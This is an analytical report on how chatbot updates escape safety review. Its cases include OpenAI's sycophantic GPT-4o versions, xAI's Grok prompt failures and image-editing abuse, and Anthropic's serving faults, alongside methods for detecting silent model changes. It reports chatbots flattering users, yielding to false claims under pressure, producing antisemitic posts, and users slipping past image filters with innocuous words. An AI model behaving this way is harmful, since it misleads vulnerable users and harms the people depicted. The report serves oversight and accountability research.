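There was a reasonable case for restoring GPT-4o. Adults can prefer a warmer style for harmless reasons, and suddenly losing a familiar chatbot can distress someone who relies on it. But the people most eager to get the model back probably included some who had become dependent on its validation. Restoring it as an option protected most users, because they stayed with the default, but some of the most attached users still had the product that worried safety staff.

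In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. He said this less than two weeks after the safety update, before the company had published its test results. Users could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". An optional personality is safer in one respect than a flattering default, because users know they have changed something. This helps less when someone chooses a friendly chatbot because they want it to agree with them.

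That month, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

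The memo doesn't show that anyone weakened a safety test, and OpenAI could have tried to reach the target with faster answers or new features. But it gave staff a reason to prefer whichever version brought more people back each day, and HH had won its A/B test partly on that basis. Turley also presented the safer model as a commercial problem while the company was promising to give safety warnings more weight.

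OpenAI adjusted the chatbot's tone repeatedly in the following months. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026, then "more measured and grounded" on 10 February. On 3 March it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, which added fewer caveats and refused to continue less often. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says these changes came directly from user feedback and concerned problems that don't always show up in benchmarks. On 16 March, OpenAI cut back the model's teasers.

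OpenAI was responding quickly to complaints, including some about a habit that seems designed to prolong conversations, but it was also changing the personality of its most-used model every few weeks, in areas where standard tests are weak. Some caveats are padding, but a caveat that irritates one person may be the warning another needs, and users will mostly report the irritation.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice, while lawsuits over the model continued. It later gave users 90 days' notice before retiring o3 and 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5. GPT-4o's users were unusually attached to it and might have benefited from a longer transition, but that would also have kept the more sycophantic model in use for longer.

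### A worse self-harm score in August 2026

The August 2026 update is the clearest public test of how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. On 6 August the company replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna. It published the system card the same day, which closed the October 2025 reporting gap, at least for this update.

OpenAI had also improved its safety tests, which now used simulated users that reacted to the model's answers and pushed it towards harmful responses over a long conversation. This addressed the weakness Vasan had identified in GPT-5, since a problem may appear only after many messages. On these tests, Sol did about as well as its predecessor in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, but significantly worse on self-harm.

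OpenAI launched it anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in experiments with real users. The company said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This fits the definition of an overruled warning, but the case for launching was stronger than in April 2025. The A/B test of HH measured what users liked, while the 2026 experiments looked for the harmful behaviour itself, which corrected one of the main faults in OpenAI's earlier testing. OpenAI also used deliberately difficult simulated users, and a model can do worse with them without doing worse in ordinary conversations.

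However, OpenAI did not report the size of the online experiment when it discussed the self-harm result. Suppose one user in a thousand discusses self-harm during a test, and the share of those users who receive a bad answer rises from 5 per cent with the old model to 7 per cent with the new one. To detect that increase reliably, OpenAI would need about 2,200 of these users for each version, which means giving each version to about 2.2 million people. If the experiment was much smaller, the lack of a visible increase would be only weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

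Delaying the launch would also have kept users on a model that gave worse medical answers. OpenAI reports that Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial questions. On a test of clinicians' skills, the score rose from 38.4 to 54.0. OpenAI might have avoided some of this trade-off by sending conversations about self-harm to an older model while it investigated, much as it had used routing in 2025.

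OpenAI went ahead with this launch even though results from simulated conversations had got worse. That is hard to reconcile with its promise to block launches on rough measurements, which include simulated conversations, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI could reply that it had promised to take such results seriously, not to let every one of them stop a launch. Without a published threshold, such as a maximum acceptable fall in the self-harm score, nobody outside the company can tell how bad a result would have had to be to block the launch.

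### Sycophancy in ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI's best-known figures on sycophancy still concern GPT-5. Besides the fall in targeted tests, PCWPlus reported early measurements from real use, in which excessive agreement was 69 per cent lower among free users and 75 per cent lower among paying subscribers than with the earlier model. These reductions are substantial, and they show that OpenAI had a working sycophancy test within months of the GPT-4o failure. But PCWPlus published the figures in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT.

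Later safety documents include less about sycophancy. Neither the October 2025 addendum nor the August 2026 card's sections on safety, robustness, health and hallucination include a sycophancy score. Emotional reliance is a related but separate problem, since a model can endorse a foolish business plan without making the user emotionally dependent on the model. OpenAI may have tested both updates for sycophancy internally, but if it did, the public can't see whether the scores improved or whether a bad score could have stopped the launch.

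Flattery was still a problem in GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. On 29 October, OpenAI announced an update to make the model's answers more concise and "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notices. The update applied to signed-out users and those on the free and cheapest plans. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

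Three weeks after launch, OpenAI evidently thought that the free version flattered people too much. Either its tests had missed this or the company had at first considered the level acceptable. It gave no figures from before or after the change, so it is unclear how serious the problem was. The change may also have affected only the chatbot's manner, since a chatbot can stop calling every question brilliant and still agree with a false claim. Even so, OpenAI told users what it was changing and which plans were affected, much more than it had done with HH.

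On the same day, OpenAI revised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives an example of the judgement OpenAI now expects. If a user mentions a pregnancy in one conversation and later asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, ChatGPT should work out the purpose of the message and leave the pregnancy out.

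Broad values can cover situations that no list of rules anticipated, but they are harder to turn into tests. For example, caring about someone who shares a weak poem might mean encouraging them, while being honest might mean criticizing the poem, so a tester has to decide what a good answer would contain. An earlier revision, in August 2026, was more concrete and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The Spec already had an explicit rule against flattery when the April 2025 failure happened, so its wording matters less than whether OpenAI tests each update against it.

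Reports from users and journalists are mixed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise) covers users who think the chatbot is as sycophantic as ever. But the reporter tried five times to make it flatter and agree, and the results didn't support that view. Neither five attempts nor a collection of complaints can establish how often the problem occurs among more than a billion users.

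Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that repeated objections could make chatbots give in, even on whether the Earth is flat. Tianyu Jiang, one of the researchers, said that a model would reject an absurd claim at first, but models agreed after a few more turns. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports the finding and adds that, according to the university, AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

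Mikah Sargent, who presents a TWiT programme about AI, tested the newer GPT-6 for sycophancy. He asked for the capital of Australia, then objected to the answer three times, more forcefully each time. He also described an invented quarrel from each side to see whether the chatbot would favour whoever was speaking. But he used the "High" thinking setting and kept his saved memories out of the conversations. OpenAI ran its August 2026 safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use, and it has found that memory can make sycophancy worse. A test of how ChatGPT treats most people would need to use those lowest settings and include users whose earlier conversations contain details the model could use to flatter them.

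## Incidents at other developers, and how outsiders notice silent updates

OpenAI made HH by retraining GPT-4o, but a company can change a chatbot's behaviour just as much without any training. Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok) have publicly explained several failures caused by such changes.

### Changes that need no retraining

Besides editing a system prompt, a company can add a feature that changes what people can make with a model, or who sees the result, without changing the model itself. It can also change how it serves the model (runs it for users). Serving includes sending each request to a suitable server and picking each token (a word or part of a word) from the probabilities the model computes. A mistake in either step can spoil an answer even if the weights haven't changed since launch.

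Developers disclose little about which tests they repeat after such changes. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had run a set of evaluations before editing one system prompt, but didn't name them. xAI said in 2025 that it had a review process for prompt edits, but didn't say whether it also tested how the model responded to them. Reviewers can catch an unauthorised or careless edit, but they can't tell from its wording alone how a model will apply it to thousands of different posts.

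### Grok's prompts in May and July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly on X when someone tags its account, @grok. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt for those replies. xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the South African site IT-Online. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies to posts about other subjects, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI gave the date of the edit but did not say how long it stayed in force.

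The person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every edit. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

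This incident doesn't fit any of the three senses of escaping review. xAI's rules covered the edit, so there was no scope gap, and nobody reviewed it, so there was no test that missed the problem and no warning to overrule. It happened because xAI's controls were weak enough for one person to change a public chatbot alone. xAI should already have known about this weakness, because it had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources (The Decoder, 2025).

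The July failure began when xAI deliberately edited Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into @grok. The company later said this update had accidentally added obsolete instructions to the bot's prompt and was live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July and froze the account that evening, though people could still talk to Grok in private.

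The Californian broadcaster KEYT listed the instructions that xAI blamed. xAI had told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It had also told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which is risky when the post is hateful, and to write engaging replies that sounded human.

With that last instruction, xAI explicitly asked for engaging replies, so engagement played a part in the incident. It played a different part in the GPT-4o launch, where OpenAI chose the version that brought people back more often. Weak control over changes explains the July failure better than engagement does, because a code update restored old instructions without anyone noticing. If xAI's new checks applied only to direct edits of the prompt, they would have missed this update, but the company hasn't said what they covered.

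xAI's explanation also leaves some doubt about the cause. On 8 July the company removed the "politically incorrect" line that it had added over the weekend, so it was correcting more than the accidental update. Musk blamed the underlying model as well. In a post that the technology site Maginative reproduced, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations are compatible, since a prompt can bring out tendencies that a model learned in training. But if Musk was right, better control of prompts would only have hidden the problem.

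American lawmakers asked xAI later that month whether it had followed its usual evaluation process before the May and July updates, and whether the evaluations had shown any sign of trouble. Senator John Hickenlooper's office published their questions in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The answers would help to classify the July case as a measurement gap, if xAI tested the weekend edit and saw nothing wrong, or as an overruled warning, if it saw antisemitic answers and released the edit anyway.

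Grok has had more problems since then. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X began an urgent investigation in March 2026. In August, Grok sent some users gibberish, which xAI called a temporary bug, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). Neither incident can be counted as a failure to review an update until xAI explains its cause, since racist posts, for example, can also appear when users find a new way to provoke an old model.

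### Grok's image editing

Grok's most harmful public failure involved images. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) traces how its image features expanded. Grok could generate images from August 2024, and in March 2025 xAI let people request them publicly by tagging @grok. About a month later, users could also ask @grok to edit existing images. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

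Within days, users were making sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. They got past Grok's filters by using innocent-sounding words such as "paint" or "floss". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave a lower estimate of 1.8 million. The Commissioner took no position on the exact number.

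Both companies had assessed the privacy risks of Grok's image tools, but the assessments had not kept up with the product. X Corp., which runs X, had assessed the December 2024 image model but didn't add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, eight months after its launch. xAI had assessed Grok as a whole but not the @grok account, which it argued needed no separate assessment because it only gave people another way to use existing functions. But @grok also posted each result in a public thread, where the person in the picture and people they knew might see it.

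The companies left this out of their own review because they treated a new way of using an old function as if it carried no new risk. Poor judgement also contributed, as xAI had considered that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation but rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The rush to add features explains the episode better than the pursuit of engagement does. The Commissioner concluded that the companies had launched image editing without properly assessing its risks, and that stronger safeguards at the start would probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost.

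The companies were also slow to fix the problem. They began investigating on 28 December but didn't block such requests to @grok until 8 January, or in Grok's other versions until 14 January. X Corp. later said it had cut violations by about half, but the Commissioner objected that the starting number was unclear.

The Commissioner found in June 2026 that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. They disagreed and rejected the Commissioner's recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine, but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026). Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened another the same month. It was still open in mid-October, with no finding on whether X had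 failed to protect people from illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

### Anthropic's degraded answers

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave worse answers in August and September 2025 for reasons unrelated to pleasing users. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Learn Anthropic, 2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's own explanation, describes three faults in how the company served its models.

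From 5 August, Anthropic's software misrouted about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which raised the misrouted share to a peak of 16 per cent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

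On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A code update the same day exposed a third fault, in how Claude picks its next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes discarded the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had already fixed the underlying problem. With this bug, the same prompt could succeed once and then fail.

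Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may hardly affect a test score. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic described two of the faults in an incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five weeks after the first had begun, and thanked users for reports that had helped to find them.

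Weak control over changes to the serving systems best explains this measurement gap. Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough and didn't run continuously on the systems that served the public. The company promised to correct both. Nobody has shown that the faults made Claude dangerous.

In spring 2026 Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code. Programmers use this tool more than the general public does, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains unusually clearly how small changes got past the company's tests.

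| Change | In force | Reason for it | What testing found before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits made the program seem frozen | Slightly less intelligent answers, which Anthropic accepted |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | Nothing, though a bug repeated the deletion at every turn |
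| System prompt limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | A new model wrote too much | Nothing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop |

The lower reasoning effort resembles an overruled warning, since Anthropic's own tests had shown a small loss of quality. It is a mild case because the company explained the change and users could reverse it, although most kept the new default. The deletion bug and the length limits were cases of measurement gaps. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

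The first two changes were meant to speed up answers, and the length limits were meant to make the tool less wordy. Because the changes affected different users at different times, people reported very different symptoms over six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and remove lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It also plans a more gradual release for any change that might make answers worse.

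### Fixed versions and moving names

Outsiders who want to detect such changes first need to know which version they are testing. Many providers let programmers request a fixed version by a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of an alias such as "deepseek-chat". If answers under an alias change overnight, the provider may have pointed the alias to a different version. A change under a dated name suggests that the provider altered something it had implied would stay the same.

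Even if a model's name includes a date, the provider can change its hardware or compress the model by storing its weights less precisely, and either can affect the answers. Users of a consumer app usually see a name with no date, such as GPT-5.2 Instant, and can't go back to last week's version. The app also adds a system prompt, memory and sometimes a router, which are missing when a researcher tests the model through the API. Anthropic's three changes of 2026 didn't affect its API, so a researcher who tested Claude there every day would have found nothing wrong.

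### Repeating the same test

The simplest way to detect a change in a model is to ask it the same questions again. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) made this approach famous by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made GPT-4 much less capable.

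Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the test showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. Every number tested was prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't, so neither seemed to be working out the answer. If half the numbers had not been prime, a model that always answered yes and one that always answered no would both have scored 50 per cent. Much of the drop in working programs came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which the test treated as part of the program.

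The objection is right about capability, but it matters less for safety, because a chatbot that can still challenge a delusion but no longer does has become more dangerous. The paper's bigger limitation here is that it compared two versions that OpenAI openly offered under different dates, so it did not catch a silent update.

Catching a silent update requires repeating the same test often, which can be expensive. A project called DailyBench ran a set of standard questions on five models four times a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench's developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

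### Cheaper ways to detect a change

Chauvin and colleagues found a way to check a model for changes every hour for a few cents a year. They send it the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These are far more informative than the token itself because they can shift noticeably even when the most likely token stays the same.

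They also fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compare averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in an earlier group of replies, bᵢ is its average in a later group, and the groups contain n different tokens, then the size of the change is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose the average for one token moves from −1.2 to −2.6 and the average for another moves from −2.0 to −0.9. The differences are 1.4 and 1.1, so S is 1.25. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers pool all the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate S, repeating the process many times. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

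The researchers compared the method with two others on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. Accuracy here means the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
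| Comparison of longer written answers | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 API endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) from ten providers for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Anyone can download and check such a model, but a company hosting it may be running something different. Lambda and Nebius, two hosting companies, told the researchers that they couldn't share details of the suspected changes, and xAI didn't reply. The team found no changes in the 19 endpoints from OpenAI, which included a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. OpenAI was updating the default model in ChatGPT during the same months, so a developer can keep its dated versions stable for programmers while changing the product the public uses.

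The method needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many providers, returned them. Nobody confirmed the 37 changes, and the method can't tell whether a change came from retraining or new hardware. The researchers cite three Grok incidents of 2025 as a reason for such monitoring, but xAI's faulty prompts were in the version of Grok on X, so a monitor that queried xAI's API would have missed them.

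Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. The researchers compared each day's 24 replies with those of the day before, and flagged a change only if S was above 1 and far outside its usual range. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests, an hourly check would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and at the 16 per cent peak, about four times a day. Even then, if the wrong servers' replies were different enough to give an S of 3 on their own, the daily average would have moved by only 0.5, half the amount needed.

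*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need log probabilities, so it could cover many APIs that withhold them. Its software searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next tokens. A tiny change to the model can shift which token it favors, so the output can reveal the change. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only the model's visible output.

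Neither method shows whether a change made a model safer, more flattering or just faster. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using theirs as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. A researcher could check a model every hour for almost nothing and run an expensive sycophancy test only when the check detects a change.

### Prompts, release notes and complaints

People can often see a prompt change directly if they have the text. xAI publishes the prompts for its chat assistant and for @grok on GitHub, where each edit has a date, so reporters could quote the "politically incorrect" line from July 2025. Later that month, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI edited the prompt, and Willison linked to the exact change, an instruction to give independent analysis rather than rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

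But a published prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the sentence about offending politically correct people that xAI had blamed for the July failure. It wasn't there, so anyone monitoring the repository on 7 and 8 July would have missed it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each one automatically when it goes live.

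Other prompts become public because users persuade chatbots to reveal them, as happened with OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o. *System Prompts Leaks*, a regularly updated online collection, includes prompts for versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Leaks are less reliable than published prompts because a chatbot can omit or invent parts. A company may also give different users different prompts during an A/B test, so two genuine leaks can differ.

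OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates is valuable because release notes can explain changes that outsiders would struggle to identify. But a company can't announce a fault it hasn't noticed. In August 2025, Claude's users were getting bad answers weeks before Anthropic could explain what had gone wrong.

User complaints remain the broadest source of evidence because they cover the finished product, including its prompt, features and servers. They are also noisy. Anthropic began investigating reports about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints work best for detecting faults that people can see and dislike, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence, and much less well for detecting a slight increase in flattery.

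## Whether developers' safety frameworks cover an update

A safety framework protects people from a bad update only if it covers both the kind of change and the kind of harm. If a company has to test every retrained model for help with biological weapons, it will test a new version of GPT-4o, but those tests won't measure flattery. If it has to test for flattery only when it launches a newly named model, the new version will reach the public without that test. HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, fell outside the company's framework on both counts.

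### The scope of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI began rolling out HH, the version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in force was the one it had revised nine days earlier, on 15 April. When OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework in May 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from AI.

Under section 3.2, OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated release if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold". It excludes deployments whose risks OpenAI has already dealt with in a Safeguards Report, an internal document on how well its protections work. OpenAI's examples show how much coverage depends on capability. They include every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system (one that can act on its own) that substantially extends what AI can do. A significant new feature counts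 if it means OpenAI's earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Incremental updates count only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

Footnote 6 further narrows the rule on incremental updates. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions that it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from that model, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. High is the lower of the framework's two thresholds, and in biology it means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which includes the post-training that produced HH.

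Under these rules, an unexpected increase in a model's capabilities gives developers no reason to run the tests that would reveal it. Routine benchmarks partly solve this problem. If an update raised a model's science and coding scores far more than planned, OpenAI would have a reason to check whether the model had also become better at designing pathogens. But a change in how the model treats an upset user might not show up in those scores.

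The framework also covers only severe harm, which by OpenAI's definition means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also studies five less developed risks, such as nuclear weapons and models that undermine their own safeguards. None of these categories covers the effect of an ordinary conversation on the user.

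OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the April revision. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and that the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations. It also said it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being.

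Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have stopped HH, because testing whether a model can change people's minds doesn't show whether it is sycophantic and agrees with what they already think. HH might have been no better than its predecessor at talking people out of their political opinions, even though it praised business plans indiscriminately. But persuasion was the category closest to the way a chatbot influences its users, and OpenAI could have broadened it.

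### How the April 2025 update fared under those rules

OpenAI had good grounds for treating HH as exempt. It stated in the framework that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so GPT-4o was below the High threshold. HH was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, and there was little reason to expect that it could help a novice make a weapon. Sam Altman did announce that the update had improved the model's "intelligence", but the improvement was modest and the model was still well short of the company's best. The memory improvements could count as a new feature, but remembering details about a user doesn't bring a model closer to the threshold.

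Even if a safety framework covered an update, the update would also have had to threaten a harm that the framework covers. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it poses meets five criteria, and sycophancy fits some of them better than others.

| OpenAI's criterion | Would sycophancy in ChatGPT meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm | Arguably, since a chatbot can encourage many people to stop taking medication |
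| Measurable: tests of capability closely track the harm | Partly, since sycophancy tests measure what a model tends to do, not what it is able to do |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or comparable economic damage | Only if one adds up many separate cases |
| Net new: impossible on that scale with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, since friends, online forums and earlier chatbots could also encourage delusions, though none could talk to so many people |
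| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Mostly not, since OpenAI can restore an older version within a day, though it can't undo a death |

The size of the harm alone doesn't rule sycophancy out. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even one grave injury for every 100,000 users would have meant 5,000 injuries, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the injuries to happen in a single incident. Nobody has shown that HH hurt anywhere near that many people. The last two criteria do more to exclude sycophancy.

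OpenAI's method of testing for dangerous capabilities would also have been the wrong way to test HH for sycophancy. Testers try to approximate the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, using its most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This makes sense for weapons, because a model that can help someone make one is a risk even if it usually declines. Sycophancy concerns what a model does by default for someone who isn't trying to extract anything. HH and the version before it could have had the same abilities and still responded very differently to a man who said he'd stopped taking his medication.

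OpenAI did mention something close to sycophancy in an appendix. For very capable models, OpenAI may need to argue that the model won't cause severe harm on its own, and one possible argument is that the model reliably follows instructions. The appendix lists "lying to the user to appease them" as an example of evidence against that claim. But the appendix is illustrative and applies only after a model has reached a High threshold, so the framework didn't require anyone to look for this kind of dishonesty in GPT-4o.

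OpenAI didn't violate the framework by launching HH. It skipped no required test, and it didn't have to publish a report because it had promised to publish results only for "major deployments". HH did contradict the Model Spec's rule against flattery, but OpenAI had no check for flattery that could block a launch. That weakens OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion from the framework, because the company had moved the risk out of a policy with thresholds, a review committee and board oversight, and partly into a document whose rule against flattery it wasn't testing.

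Changing only footnote 6 or only the list of tracked risks would not have helped. If OpenAI had deleted the footnote and tested every update, it would have tested HH on biology and hacking, and HH would presumably have passed. If it had kept the footnote but added sycophancy to the tracked risks, it still would not have had to test HH, which was a fine-tuned version with no expected jump in capability.

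Even with both changes, the staff who objected to HH would not have had a veto. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews covered launches and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can also act without the group, although the company's board can reverse their decisions. Coverage would have given the Model Behavior team a formal place to send its warning and a written decision to cite afterwards, neither of which it had in April 2025.

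Footnote 6 matters less as models improve, because it exempts only versions of models below the High threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the higher Critical level in hacking. But section 3.2 still exempts an update to such a model if an existing Safeguards Report covers its risks. If a more sycophantic version were easier to talk out of refusing a dangerous request, the old report would overstate the protection. The available evidence suggests otherwise, because the warmer models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

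### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to satisfy Californian and European law, addresses updates more directly. It says that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations of a model, and that the occasions "may include" the release of an updated version. OpenAI could therefore release several updates without running any of these evaluations and still comply with the framework. When it does run them, the results would help it decide whether to add safeguards or revise its Model Report, the safety report it writes for each covered model.

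OpenAI makes a firmer promise about the reports themselves for models subject to the EU's AI Act. It will carry out a risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. Because these go beyond capability, an agent that starts sending people unprompted messages could count as a riskier use of a model even if the model's weights haven't changed. An incident like the one in April 2025 might also count if it were serious enough, but users would already have had the update by then.

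OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It doesn't consider updating a report necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so two or three would typically have fallen between decisions. It launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and was already updating GPT-5.5 Instant by early summer. The faster models that most people use may not be among the "most capable" ones that the promise covers.

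The second framework does include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. It sets out levels of risk for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It also argues that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing a model beforehand.

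That argument is reasonable for propaganda, because a single post from an influence operation can look harmless, and the campaign may be visible only when an investigator compares hundreds of accounts. It is much weaker for sycophancy, because a developer can give a candidate version a few hundred bad business plans before launch and count how many it praises. HH might not have qualified as manipulation, since neither OpenAI nor the model's users were running a campaign.

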